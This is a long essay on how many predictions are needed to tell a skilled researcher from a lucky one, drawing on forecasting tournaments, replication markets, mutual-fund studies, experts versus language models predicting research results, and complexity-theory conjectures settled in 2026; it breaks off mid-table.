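Suppose a researcher makes a series of yes-or-no calls, each with 70% confidence. If the researcher has that much skill, the calls come true 70% of the time, compared with half the time if the researcher is flipping a coin. Every correct call multiplies the odds on skill by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and every wrong call multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Seven correct calls out of ten therefore multiply the odds by 1.4⁷ × 0.6³, or about 2.3. An evaluator who started at even odds would still see a 30% chance that the researcher was flipping a coin.

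Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to work out the average evidence per question. If the researcher really has the skill, it is

0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.082.

Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 36 questions. Odds of 1,000 to 1 require about 6.9, or 84 questions. At three independent outcomes a year, that is 12 years and 28 years. The same calculation for other levels of skill gives very different answers:

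| Share of calls that come true | Share under the rival hypothesis | Evidence per question | Questions for 20 to 1 | Questions for 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 0.082 | 36 | 84 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.368 | 8 | 19 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.026 | 116 | 268 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.071 | 42 | 97 |

These figures assume even starting odds that the researcher has the skill. An evaluator who started at a 1 in 50 chance would need evidence favoring skill by nearly 1,000 to 1 to reach odds of 20 to 1.

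An enhanced researcher needs to outperform good specialists, so beating coin-flipping is not enough. If the specialists' predictions come true 70% of the time and the enhanced researcher's 80% of the time, the third row applies, and the required 116 questions would take 39 years at three a year.

The evaluator can speed this up by choosing questions on which the researcher and the specialists disagree. Suppose the researcher says 90%, the specialists say 30%, and such events happen 90% of the time. Each question then contributes 0.79 on average, so four are enough for 20 to 1. Questions on which everyone gives the same probability add no evidence.

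Luck makes the waiting times less dependable than the table suggests. A researcher whose true accuracy is 70% has about a 9% chance of finishing 36 questions with a record that fits coin-flipping better than skill. For a 90% chance of reaching 20 to 1 in favour of skill in a fixed-length test, an evaluator needs about 95 questions.

The evaluator can check the record after every outcome and stop early once it is good enough. A coin-flipper's next call multiplies the odds by 1.4 or 0.6 with equal chance, and these average 1, so no more than one coin-flipper in twenty will reach 20 to 1, however long the evaluator keeps checking.

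### Thirty calls without a mistake

Researchers as reliable as the enhancement proposal requires would build up flawless records, but a flawless record shows less than one might think. If the true failure rate is *f*, then the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally reject any failure rate that would make the record less than 5% likely, and solving (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

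*f* ≈ ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, 30 confident calls without a mistake are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 correct calls in a row, or a century at three a year. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

A best guess would be lower than this limit. Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would, after thirty successes, put the chance of failure on the next call at 1 in 32. But the record is weak evidence for distinguishing among low failure rates, which is the range that matters. Thirty straight successes are about 23 times as likely from a researcher who fails once in a thousand calls as from one who fails once in ten, but only 1.3 times as likely as from one who fails once in a hundred.

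To show that the invented researcher believed in only one failing plan in a thousand, the evaluator would need a record of about 3,000 failing plans that the researcher had examined without believing in any of them. Plans that worked do not count towards the 3,000, because they gave the researcher no chance to be fooled. Plans that any specialist would have rejected count for little, since the evaluator is worried about the persuasive ones. Somebody also has to try or refute a plan before anyone can record it as a failure.

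### Outcomes with a common cause

These calculations all assume that outcomes are independent. A researcher's forecasts rarely are, because they tend to come from the same few beliefs. Thirty forecasts about what AI systems will do by 2029 might all depend partly on whether companies keep adding computing power at the current rate. A researcher who is right about that will get many of the thirty right.

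The cost is easy to calculate if every pair of outcomes has the same correlation *r*. The average of *n* such outcomes, each with variance σ², has variance

(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

while the average of *m* independent outcomes has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent outcomes that the record is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With thirty outcomes and a correlation *r* of only 0.1, *m* is about 8, so the thirty count as about eight independent outcomes. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps. Three hundred raise *m* only to 9.7, and it can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 10 here. The formula strictly applies to averages, so it gives only a rough discount for likelihood ratios or the rule of three. Still, if thirty calls without an error count as eight, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 10% to about 30%.

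Spreading the questions over unrelated topics recovers most of the loss. Thirty outcomes in ten groups of three, with the same correlation of 0.1 within each group and none between groups, carry as much information as 25 independent outcomes. But an evaluator could not reliably detect a correlation of 0.1 from thirty outcomes, so they would have to guess which forecasts share a cause. With an enhanced researcher, the evaluator would be guessing at how beliefs they may not understand are related. Asking the researcher which forecasts would fail together is a sensible start, but it relies on an honest answer.

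### The best of a thousand records

If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, on average about one of them will get every question right. If they guess on thirty questions, two or three will get at least 23 right, while a researcher skilled enough to be right 70% of the time would average 21. Someone who meets only those two or three people will find them very impressive.

The remedy is to count everyone who could have ended up on top. If one person in the thousand is right 70% of the time and the rest are guessing, evidence of 1,000 to 1 in someone's favour gives only about even odds that they are the skilled one. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 120 questions in total. With ten candidates, the correction adds only about 28 questions, and the first enhanced researchers would be few. But selection can also happen later, for example when a researcher gets to run a programme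 because some early bets paid off, or when supporters quote the best five of fifty forecasts. A simple protection is to use the old record only to decide whom to test, and then to count only new outcomes.

ForecastBench is a public ranking of AI and human forecasters. On some questions, entrants see a prediction market's price, which they can copy as their forecast. A forum post, *The copier line*, tested 527 entrants against that price. Even if none had an advantage over it, the usual one-in-twenty standard would produce about 26 apparent winners by chance. After allowing for the number of tests, the post found that no entrant beat the price and 442 did worse.

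Investment researchers have worked on this problem the longest, because there are thousands of mutual funds and the best advertise their records. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) separated luck from skill by simulating a world without skill. They began with each fund's alpha, the part of its average return that its exposure to broad market risks does not explain. They subtracted the estimated alpha from each fund's returns, so that no simulated fund had any real advantage. Then they repeatedly drew months at random from the real history and recalculated every fund's alpha after each draw. They used the same months for all funds in a draw, which preserved the tendency of funds to do well or badly together. The results showed how good the best funds would look by luck alone.

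The real funds did not look much better. Few had enough skill to cover their costs. When Fama and French added back the costs in the funds' expense ratios, they found signs of skill at the very top and of its opposite at the very bottom. This result is evidence of how many managers are skilled, but it doesn't identify them. Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance* points out that bad managers who get lucky also land at the top, and reports that Fama and French expected low-cost index funds to do about as well as the top 3% of active funds.

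Even this conclusion is disputed. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Harvey and Liu (2022) showed that the Fama-French method can miss funds with large real advantages because of a problem with its sampling, and that an earlier method, by Kosowski and colleagues, finds skill far too often, even when no fund has any. Financial economists disagreed for more than a decade about how to interpret fund returns, even though funds report them every month as plain numbers.

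Comparing the actual spread of records with the spread that luck would produce also works for forecasters. If everyone guesses on thirty yes-or-no questions, luck spreads their scores with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Suppose the actual standard deviation is 12 points. Variances add, so luck accounts for about 83 of the 144 units of variance, and skill accounts for the other 61, or 42%. Someone who scored 70% when the average was 50% should then expect to keep about 42% of that 20-point lead and score about 58% next time.

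This correction requires many comparable people. A handful of enhanced researchers would be too few to estimate how widely skill varies among them. If the evaluator used the spread among ordinary researchers instead, the correction would pull an enhanced researcher's score towards the ordinary average, and the evaluator would count the extra skill they were looking for as luck.

### Faster ways to find good forecasters

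The Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a US government forecasting tournament, picked out its best forecasters by asking more than 100 questions in a season of about nine months and inviting the top 2% to work as "superforecasters" in the next. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, still recommend this method to anyone with the resources, starting with thousands of forecasters. A participant in the project wrote in the newsletter *Telling the Future* that it takes on the order of 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. That is close to the 95 questions calculated above, although the settings differ. Identifying the best forecasters seems worth the effort, since *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that small, elite crowds made better forecasts than larger, less skilled ones.

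Atanasov and Himmelstein examined how stable such rankings are, using data on 515 of the project's forecasters. When they split each person's questions at random into two halves, scores on the two halves correlated at 0.74. But earlier work had found correlations of only 0.37 and 0.44 between people's ranks in one season and the next. In prediction markets, where the measure was money earned, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18. A high rank in one season is therefore a rather weak predictor of a high rank in the next.

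The scores partly measured diligence. Forecasters could update their answers until a question closed, and those who did so often, in small steps, tended to be more accurate. Scores on people's last forecasts had a correlation of 0.83 between the two halves, compared with 0.68 for their first forecasts. A belief that a researcher records about an open problem and then leaves for ten years is much more like a first forecast.

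A hundred questions is too many for most purposes, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. The most successful one, the proxy score, can be computed before outcomes are known. It replaces the outcome in the Brier score with the crowd's combined forecast *c*, so the penalty is (*p* − *c*)². In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, proxy scores on one half of the questions had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy on the other half, and 0.52 when they used only first forecasts. The crowd's forecast can even be a better standard than the outcome, because a single outcome is noisy. If a good forecaster says 70% and the event doesn't happen, the forecast scores badly against the outcome but well against a crowd that also said 70%. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, a study with 894 participants, found that scores based on peers' forecasts captured ability more efficiently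 than scores based on outcomes. Hege and Kutyniok (2026) found that proxy scores predicted language models' future performance almost as well as Brier scores did, provided that the crowd's forecasts were combined in the right way.

This shortcut would penalise an enhanced researcher for knowing something the crowd does not. Suppose specialists give an experiment a 20% chance of success, the enhanced researcher gives it 90%, and 90% is correct. The researcher's proxy penalty is 0.49, while a specialist who agrees with the crowd gets a perfect 0. If the evaluator waits for outcomes, the expected Brier scores are 0.09 for the researcher and 0.58 for the specialist. Atanasov and Himmelstein warn that proxy scores may miss accurate forecasters with unique views, but they also expect these measures to add the most value in tournaments about existential risk, where many of the questions take decades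 to settle. A crowd of other enhanced researchers would be a better benchmark, but only if its members had formed their opinions independently.

Habits such as frequent updating are not a much safer guide. Small updates correlated with accuracy among volunteers who were following the news, but someone who understood a problem much better might be right to change their mind rarely and by a lot. People can also imitate a habit once they know they are judged on it. Self-assessment was the worst guide, since forecasters' ratings of their own expertise did not correlate with their accuracy.

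### What an hour of testing can tell

Another approach is to test the mental abilities that forecasting seems to require. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 1,194 people a battery of cognitive tests and asked them to forecast 36 quantities, such as economic figures. The tests included pattern completion, updating on new evidence, and denominator neglect, which is the tendency to think 9 in 100 is a better chance than 1 in 10. Test results correlated with forecasting accuracy at about 0.67. In a pilot with 170 people, a 17-minute selection of tests did nearly as well as the full 103-minute battery, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.70.

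Members of the same group have turned this work into a one-hour test that also includes some real forecasting questions. In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, Himmelstein, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) report that the test explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy, and that the top 20% of those tested forecast about as well as superforecasters. *Telling the Future* puts the variance explained at just over 60%, and at about 40% for the cognitive tasks alone. One-third of the superforecasters, who were already known to be excellent, scored at or below the 75th percentile.

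Merkle and colleagues found that most of the tests provide more information about weak forecasters than about strong ones, and the newsletter's author suspects that none of them captures what makes the best forecasters better than the merely competent. Many of the tests also have no natural maximum, so Merkle and colleagues used the highest score in their pilot of 170 people recruited on Facebook. Anyone who later did better would count as having tied with the pilot's top scorer, which they acknowledge limits the model's ability to tell exceptional people apart.

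Removing the ceiling would not solve the problem, because a correlation across the whole population may not hold among the highest scorers. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the hypothetical example of a tournament open only to people with IQs above 140, where IQ would probably do little to predict who wins. Their analysis assumed straight-line relationships, so it could not show which measures work near the top of the range. In their data, a combined measure of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, correlated with accuracy at only 0.27. Enhanced researchers would score above everyone in these studies, and their very high scores would be little more than evidence that the enhancement had worked.

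A proficiency test could still establish a minimum level of skill. In an hour, it could reveal an important weakness in an enhanced researcher, such as poor updating on evidence or denominator neglect. A top score would show that the researcher reasons about probabilities at least as well as the best ordinary people tested, but not how much better, or whether any advantage extends to choosing research problems.

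### Asking for numbers instead of yes or no

The most promising way to identify people of unusual ability from fewer outcomes is to change the questions. A yes-or-no question leaves out most of what happened, including how narrowly a probe missed its threshold. An evaluator could instead ask for the five values that the researcher thinks the result has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling at or below. The score then depends on how far those values were from the result.

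In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) compared this format with the more common one, in which people divide probability among fixed ranges. Their 1,147 participants answered questions in both formats. Accuracy on three of the surveys explained 66% of the variance in accuracy on two others when people gave numbers, but only 17% when they gave probabilities. The number format reached acceptable reliability with as few as six questions. It confused people more often, and some gave values in the wrong order, but a researcher could learn it in an afternoon.

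Six questions were enough to rank members of the public, who differ a great deal. Telling an enhanced researcher from a good specialist could take more or fewer, depending on the size of the gap. Suppose both make errors that follow a bell curve centred on the truth, and the researcher's errors are typically half as large. Each question then provides an average of

ln 2 + 1/8 − 1/2 ≈ 0.32

in evidence for the researcher's smaller errors, and about ten questions give odds of 20 to 1. At three a year that is a little over three years, against 39 for the yes-or-no comparison between 80% and 70%. The two comparisons assume different gaps in skill, so the saving is not all due to the format. But the score needs no crowd to agree with and has no highest score set by earlier participants, and it keeps improving as the errors shrink.

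A test of forecasting skill needs hard questions. Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, fitted a statistical model to 32 forecasting questions and found that the harder ones, on which people's errors were larger, measured skilled forecasters better. On an easy question a good specialist is already nearly right, so an enhanced researcher has no room to do better. There is also no room on questions that are hard only because the result is close to random. The useful questions are those on which specialists make large errors that someone with more insight could avoid. The evaluator cannot always tell beforehand which questions those are, and many decisions about what to work on do not come with a number to predict.

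## How well researchers predict the results of experiments

Experiments give researchers something definite to predict, and their results often arrive within months. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* points out that a single event can rarely settle a scientific hypothesis, but people can agree in advance on how to judge the outcome of one experiment. Forecasting such outcomes is the fastest check on a researcher's judgment, and social scientists have tried it on a large scale.

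### Betting on replications

In psychology and economics, several teams have repeated published experiments, usually with more participants, to check the findings. Other researchers predicted the results of four of these projects. Dreber and colleagues (2015) and Forsell and colleagues (2019) covered psychology experiments. Camerer and colleagues covered economics experiments in 2016 and social science papers from *Nature* and *Science* in 2018. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled the four sets of forecasts in *Predicting replicability*.

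The forecasters were mostly academics, and they could read the original papers and the plans for the replications. They first answered a survey, giving the probability that each finding would replicate. Replication usually meant a statistically significant effect in the original direction. They then traded for up to two weeks in a prediction market, where a contract paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing if it did not. A price of 0.70 meant roughly that the traders as a group put the chance of replication at 70%. Gordon and colleagues counted any closing price or average survey answer of at least 50% as a prediction that the finding would replicate.

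| Forecasting study | Findings | Replicated | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreber, psychology | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Camerer, economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Camerer, *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| Forsell, psychology | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

The markets correctly predicted whether 75 of 103 findings would replicate. Always predicting failure would have been right for about 53. In economics, the markets did no better than always predicting success. Predictions of failure were the more accurate kind. Of the 31 findings predicted to fail, 28 did, while 47 of the 72 predicted to replicate did. The traders were also too optimistic, with an average price of 63% when only 49% of the findings replicated.

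Gordon and colleagues also compared the methods by mean absolute error, the average gap between forecast and outcome. The markets' error was clearly lower, at 0.384 compared with 0.423 for the surveys. But this scoring rule rewards exaggerated forecasts, and the market prices were more extreme than the survey averages. When they rounded every survey answer to yes or no before averaging, the surveys' error fell to 0.39. Much of the markets' advantage may therefore come from the scoring rule.

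A simple rule based only on the original study's p-value predicted replication about as well as the markets did. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, so a smaller one is usually read as stronger evidence. Findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated about 74% of the time, and the rest only 28% of the time. Predicting that only the first group would replicate would have been right about 73% of the time. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes a market that used a formula based on p-values to set its opening prices. The opening prices classified 76% of the outcomes correctly, and the closing prices 69%. The difference could easily be chance, but the traders had not visibly improved on the formula. Evaluators should check how well a rule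 like this does on the same findings before they give an enhanced researcher credit for predicting replications.

Researchers have done worse when there was no earlier result to go on. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* covers a social science programme run by DARPA (the US defence research agency) that tested hypotheses with new experiments. Thirty-nine researchers traded on 22 of these tests, and there was little evidence that they could predict the results.

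### Which forecasters do well

The replication markets measured what a crowd knew, but an evaluator has to judge one person. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, scored each forecaster individually. They paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes. Each of 18 groups saw a different paragraph in the instructions, offering, for example, a cash bonus, a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. The forecasters, 208 academics who were mainly economists and psychologists, saw the average score in three groups and predicted it for the other 15.

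The average of all 208 forecasts correlated with the results at 0.77 and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters. The typical academic was off by 169 points per group. Averaging five academics cut the error to 114 points, and averaging all of them cut it to 93, or about 5% of the typical score.

Academic standing did not make forecasts more accurate. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and the least-cited academics were the most accurate. Having published on the topic of a treatment made no difference either; the data ruled out an improvement of even 9 points. The academics had expected the most-cited among them to do better than average and PhD students to do worse, and they were wrong about both groups. The task was artificial and most people spent only about 20 minutes on it, so DellaVigna and Pope allow that expertise might matter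 more in settings with more economic or institutional detail. Still, the result supports Goldman's preference for track records over credentials.

Accuracy on one question predicted accuracy on others. DellaVigna and Pope compared each person's accuracy on one treatment, a bonus of 4 cents per 100 points, with their accuracy on the rest. Online workers who were 100 points closer on that treatment were about 31 points closer on the others. The figure was 24 points for students and only 10 for academics. DellaVigna and Pope used this measure and others, such as confidence, to select a top fifth of the students, who beat the average academic by 15%. The same method did little to identify better forecasters among the academics. So a short record can separate good forecasters from bad ones in a mixed group, but an evaluator would be comparing an enhanced researcher with specialists who are all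 fairly good. Fifteen forecasts about one button-pressing task would probably not be enough to tell them apart unless the enhanced researcher's advantage was large.

The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post studies for other people to forecast, has made longer records possible. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed its first 100 projects, which drew 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field again did not help. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects, and Vivalt advises anyone using such forecasts to shrink the predicted effects by about half.

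People who were accurate in one study tended to be accurate in others too, and evaluators need that consistency if they are to rely on track records. More confident forecasters were less accurate, but Vivalt adds that a given person's more confident forecasts were slightly more likely to be good than their less confident ones. This is another reason to use a researcher's own record when interpreting their confidence.

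The platform's *Top Forecasters* (2025) page ranks people by accuracy once they have made ten numerical forecasts with known results across at least five studies. By August 2025, the most active forecaster had made 647 predictions about 80 studies.

Subject knowledge may matter more for other kinds of forecast. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* describes two tournaments in which teams of social scientists predicted monthly social trends, such as those in political polarization and life satisfaction. On average they did no better than simple statistical models or a sample of the general public, but those with expertise in the trend they were predicting were more accurate.

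### Experts as a baseline for language models

BrainBench, a test introduced by Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2025) in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, compares how well language models and human experts predict research results. Each question shows the original version of a recent *Journal of Neuroscience* abstract and a version altered to report a substantially different result, and the task is to choose the original. The 171 human experts chose correctly about 63% of the time, and language models about 81%. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* notes that each expert saw only three of the 100 cases in which a language model had written the altered version. Three answers are far too few to distinguish an individual's skill from luck, so the 63% describes only the group.

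Spotting an altered abstract is also easier than predicting an experiment's result from its design. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, point out that even a small model can learn to spot the altered abstract more than 80% of the time. Their own task is harder and much closer to an alignment researcher's work. The forecaster reads descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training, and predicts which did better on most of a set of benchmarks.

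Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and assigned five to each of five topics they knew. Together, the groups predicted which idea in each of 45 pairs would do better in experiments, spending about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. A language model that Wen and colleagues had trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs was right on 29.

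With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. The pairs were also harder than usual, since the same system scored 77% on the full test of 1,585. But other figures from the study suggest that the experts had little basis for their predictions. Individuals agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five members guessed at random. Wen and colleagues also report 60% accuracy for the best expert on each topic, but they chose those experts by their scores on the same questions. The best of five people guessing at random on nine questions would average about 69%.

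A low baseline like this makes it easier for an enhanced researcher to stand out. If good specialists are right half the time on such pairs and the enhanced researcher 80% of the time, about 16 independent pairs would give odds of 20 to 1 that the advantage is real.

### Predicting a result and choosing an experiment

A score for predicting results doesn't measure how well a researcher judges what those results would be worth, so someone who always knew which of two ideas would win could still choose bad problems. Suppose there is money for one of two experiments. The first has a 90% chance of working and would slightly improve an existing method, worth 1 unit. The second has a 10% chance of working and would open up a new field, worth 30 units. The expected gains are 0.9 and 3, so the second is better. A researcher who wrongly gave it a 5% chance would still choose it, because its expected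 gain would be 1.5. A researcher who had both probabilities exactly right but thought the new field was worth only 5 units would choose the first, because the second's expected gain would seem to be 0.5.

Experiments are also worth running for what they teach. If everybody already gives a result a 95% chance, predicting it earns a good score, but running the experiment will probably teach little. Somebody has to think of the experiment too, and in all the studies above the forecasters were given experiments that other people had thought of.

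A policymaker who wants the most effective treatment needs to know the order of the treatments more than their exact effects. DellaVigna and Pope found that academics were better than online workers at guessing the overall level of effort, which would not help with that choice, but had no such advantage in predicting the order. The correlation between predicted and actual order was about 0.4 for both a typical academic and a typical online worker. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged the forecasts within each group, the correlation was 0.95 for the online workers and 0.83 for the academics.

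Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, tested more directly how well forecasts guide choices. From a collection of 104 papers that include forecasts, they took pairs of policies that researchers had tested against the same outcome and checked how often the forecasts favoured the better one. Some ways of combining the forecasts did better than guessing. In one of their examples, though, a group of economists badly misjudged how often strangers would return a lost wallet. They predicted 69% for an empty wallet, 69% for one with $13 in it and 66% for one with $94. The real figures were 39%, 57% and 66%.

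In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, researchers used forecasts to choose which experiments to repeat. Across the 26 they repeated, survey forecasts had a correlation of 0.476 with the outcomes. The forecasts did guide a choice about research, but only about which published findings to check.

Work on language models has the same gap. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models to predict which of two ideas would do better, and these models matched or beat much larger ones. The paper suggests using them to shortlist ideas, but acknowledges that it has no experiments showing how well that would work.

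None of these studies compares people's forecasting accuracy with the success of the projects they chose for themselves. The results from Wen and colleagues give some reason to expect the two to be only loosely connected. Natural language processing has advanced quickly even though its specialists could not predict which ideas would do better, presumably because they can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. But the case for enhancement concerns a problem that people may get only one attempt at solving. Predicting results matters more there, so an enhanced researcher who predicted ordinary experiments no better than specialists do would be a poor candidate to trust with it.

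### Finished results as a test bank

Forecasters don't have to wait for an experiment if someone has already run it and kept the result private. DellaVigna and Pope did this with an experiment they ran in May 2015. A research assistant used a script to send them daily updates on the sample size and the three groups whose results the forecasters would see. They did not look at the other results until September, after the academics had sent in their forecasts.

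An evaluator could collect finished but unpublished results from many laboratories and ask an enhanced researcher to predict them all. At nine minutes a question, the researcher would need under 18 hours to answer the 116 questions that would otherwise take 39 years to settle.

Checking predictions against experimental results adds little work only if the laboratories ran the experiments for their own reasons. Wen and colleagues tested their system on 35 unpublished ideas from an earlier study, in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. Those more than 3,600 hours of work yielded 33 usable outcomes after they removed ties. The system predicted 21 of them correctly, and random guessing would get at least that many right about one time in twelve.

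The evaluator also has to know how the results in the bank were chosen. In preliminary slides from the same project, Evans and colleagues report that many researchers collect forecasts only after seeing their own findings, and that effects cluster around zero in studies not registered before the results were known. Laboratories may also be slower to publish experiments that failed. A forecaster who knew this could score well by predicting little or no effect every time. One protection is to include every experiment that a laboratory finished in a given period. Another is to have specialists forecast the same results, with the same information about how those results were chosen.

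Leaks are a bigger problem for experimental results than for future events. Researchers talk about their results at conferences and over lunch. An enhanced researcher might hear about them, or work them out from hints such as which follow-up experiment a laboratory has just started. The evaluator can ask for results from laboratories the researcher has no contact with, and can record what the researcher had already heard. Each question can also be used only once, so the bank needs a steady supply of new ones.

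Some of the results used to score predictions will be wrong. About half of the findings in the replication projects did not hold up, and a laboratory's unpublished results are unlikely to be more reliable. If a small experiment finds an effect by chance, a researcher who correctly predicted no effect loses points. This hurts the best forecasters most, because their own errors are small and most of their measured error comes from noise in the results. Larger experiments reduce this noise. DellaVigna and Pope's had about 550 workers in each group.

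Even a large, clean bank would contain only experiments that ordinary researchers had thought of and finished. An enhanced researcher might be most valuable for proposing experiments that nobody else would have considered, and no laboratory will already have results for those.

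## Old conjectures settled in 2026 as a test of recorded beliefs

Researchers also hold beliefs about questions that no experiment can answer within months. Mathematicians record such beliefs when they state conjectures, and Pak (2020) remarks in *What if they are all wrong?* that doing so reveals their intuition and biases. An evaluator could check these beliefs against the answers, but the answers have usually come decades apart. In October 2026, however, AI companies published solutions to hundreds of open problems within a few weeks. Some of these solutions settled statements in theoretical computer science to which a leading researcher had assigned probabilities eight years earlier.

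### The four conjectures

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each involving at most three true-or-false variables, such as "*x* is true or *y* is false or *z* is true". The task is to determine whether any setting of the variables satisfies every condition. With *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ settings to try. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, described a simple improvement in an August 2026 interview, Peterman's *MIT Complexity Theorist*. Each three-variable condition rules out one of the eight settings of its variables, so an algorithm can try the other seven and move on to the rest of the problem. This takes about 1.91ⁿ steps. Researchers had reduced this to about 1.307ⁿ by 2011, according to Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*.

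The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was a conjectured limit on this progress. Under ETH, there is some fixed *c* greater than zero for which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. The strong version, SETH, concerns *k*-SAT, in which each condition may involve up to *k* variables. As *k* grows, the running times of the algorithms known before 2026 all approach 2ⁿ. SETH was the conjecture that this is unavoidable, meaning that for every ε greater than zero there is some *k* for which no algorithm solves *k*-SAT in 2^((1−ε)*n*) steps. SETH implies ETH, so a refutation of ETH also refutes SETH. Researchers used the two hypotheses to argue that many standard algorithms for other problems were close to the best possible.

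OpenAI announced on 26 October that one of its models had refuted ETH. The model had found the proof ten days earlier and checked it the next day with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The proof gives an algorithm that, for any fixed *k*, solves *k*-SAT in a number of steps that grows roughly as

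2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)).

The exponent is *n* times a fraction that shrinks towards zero, so for large enough *n* it falls below *cn*, however small *c* is. The fraction shrinks so slowly that, if the constant hidden in the O were 1, the exponent would still be about two-thirds of *n* for a problem with 2¹⁰⁰ variables. Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards and that two computer scientists posted simpler proofs.

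OpenAI had already published proofs of the other two conjectures on 6 October. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles in which each condition links two variables, and choosing a value for one leaves exactly one acceptable value for the other. Subhash Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT in a broad sense, to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the conditions can hold together from puzzles in which hardly any can. It follows that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find an approximation even slightly better than the standard method gives. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found that the AI had invented a strange new recursive code for the proof. This proof also has a Lean certificate.

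L = BPL is about algorithms whose memory grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. L is the class of problems that such algorithms can solve without randomness, and BPL is the class they can solve with coin flips and a small chance of error. The equation means that coin flips don't let these algorithms solve any additional problems.

### What researchers had written down

In *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2018), Williams published his personal probabilities for more than a dozen open statements. He gave 70% to ETH and 25% to SETH, in the table that Seto reprints. He gave 80% to P ≠ NP, the statement that some problems are not easy to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

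Williams's doubts about SETH predated the table. In *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the slides of a talk from about 2014, he wrote that he believed SETH was false and that this was the minority opinion. He was still saying so in August 2026, two months before the refutation.

Williams told Peterman that he had originally put the probability of P ≠ NP at about 75% and raised it to 80% after Scott Aaronson, a college classmate, objected. A reader on Stack Exchange (2019) quotes Williams's caveat that the values were not rigorous and that the comparison between problems mattered more.

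Other people's beliefs are harder to score. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in SETH or the Unique Games Conjecture, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them "in the near future". SETH was refuted ten years and eight months later, and he had not said how long the near future was. Moshkovitz never doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, although many of her colleagues did, but Aaronson reported this only after the proof. An anonymous reader of Fortnow's blog commented in 2018 that a recent partial result had moved them from agnostic about the conjecture to "almost certainly true". That comment predates the proof and turned out right, but nobody can add it to a named person's record.

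William Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, has several times polled theorists about whether P equals NP. The question is still open, so the polls cannot yet show who judged it well. After the October results, Gasarch (2026) described a belief about timing instead in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*. Such an admission is believable, but an evaluator who relied on recollections like this would mostly hear from people who chose to share them.

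### Scoring the sceptic

ETH turned out to be false, so Williams's 70% scored worse than an uninformed guess of 50% would have, but much better than near certainty. The table compares him with two invented colleagues, one who gave both hypotheses 95% and one who gave both 99%. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Williams on ETH (70%) | 0.49 | 1.20 |
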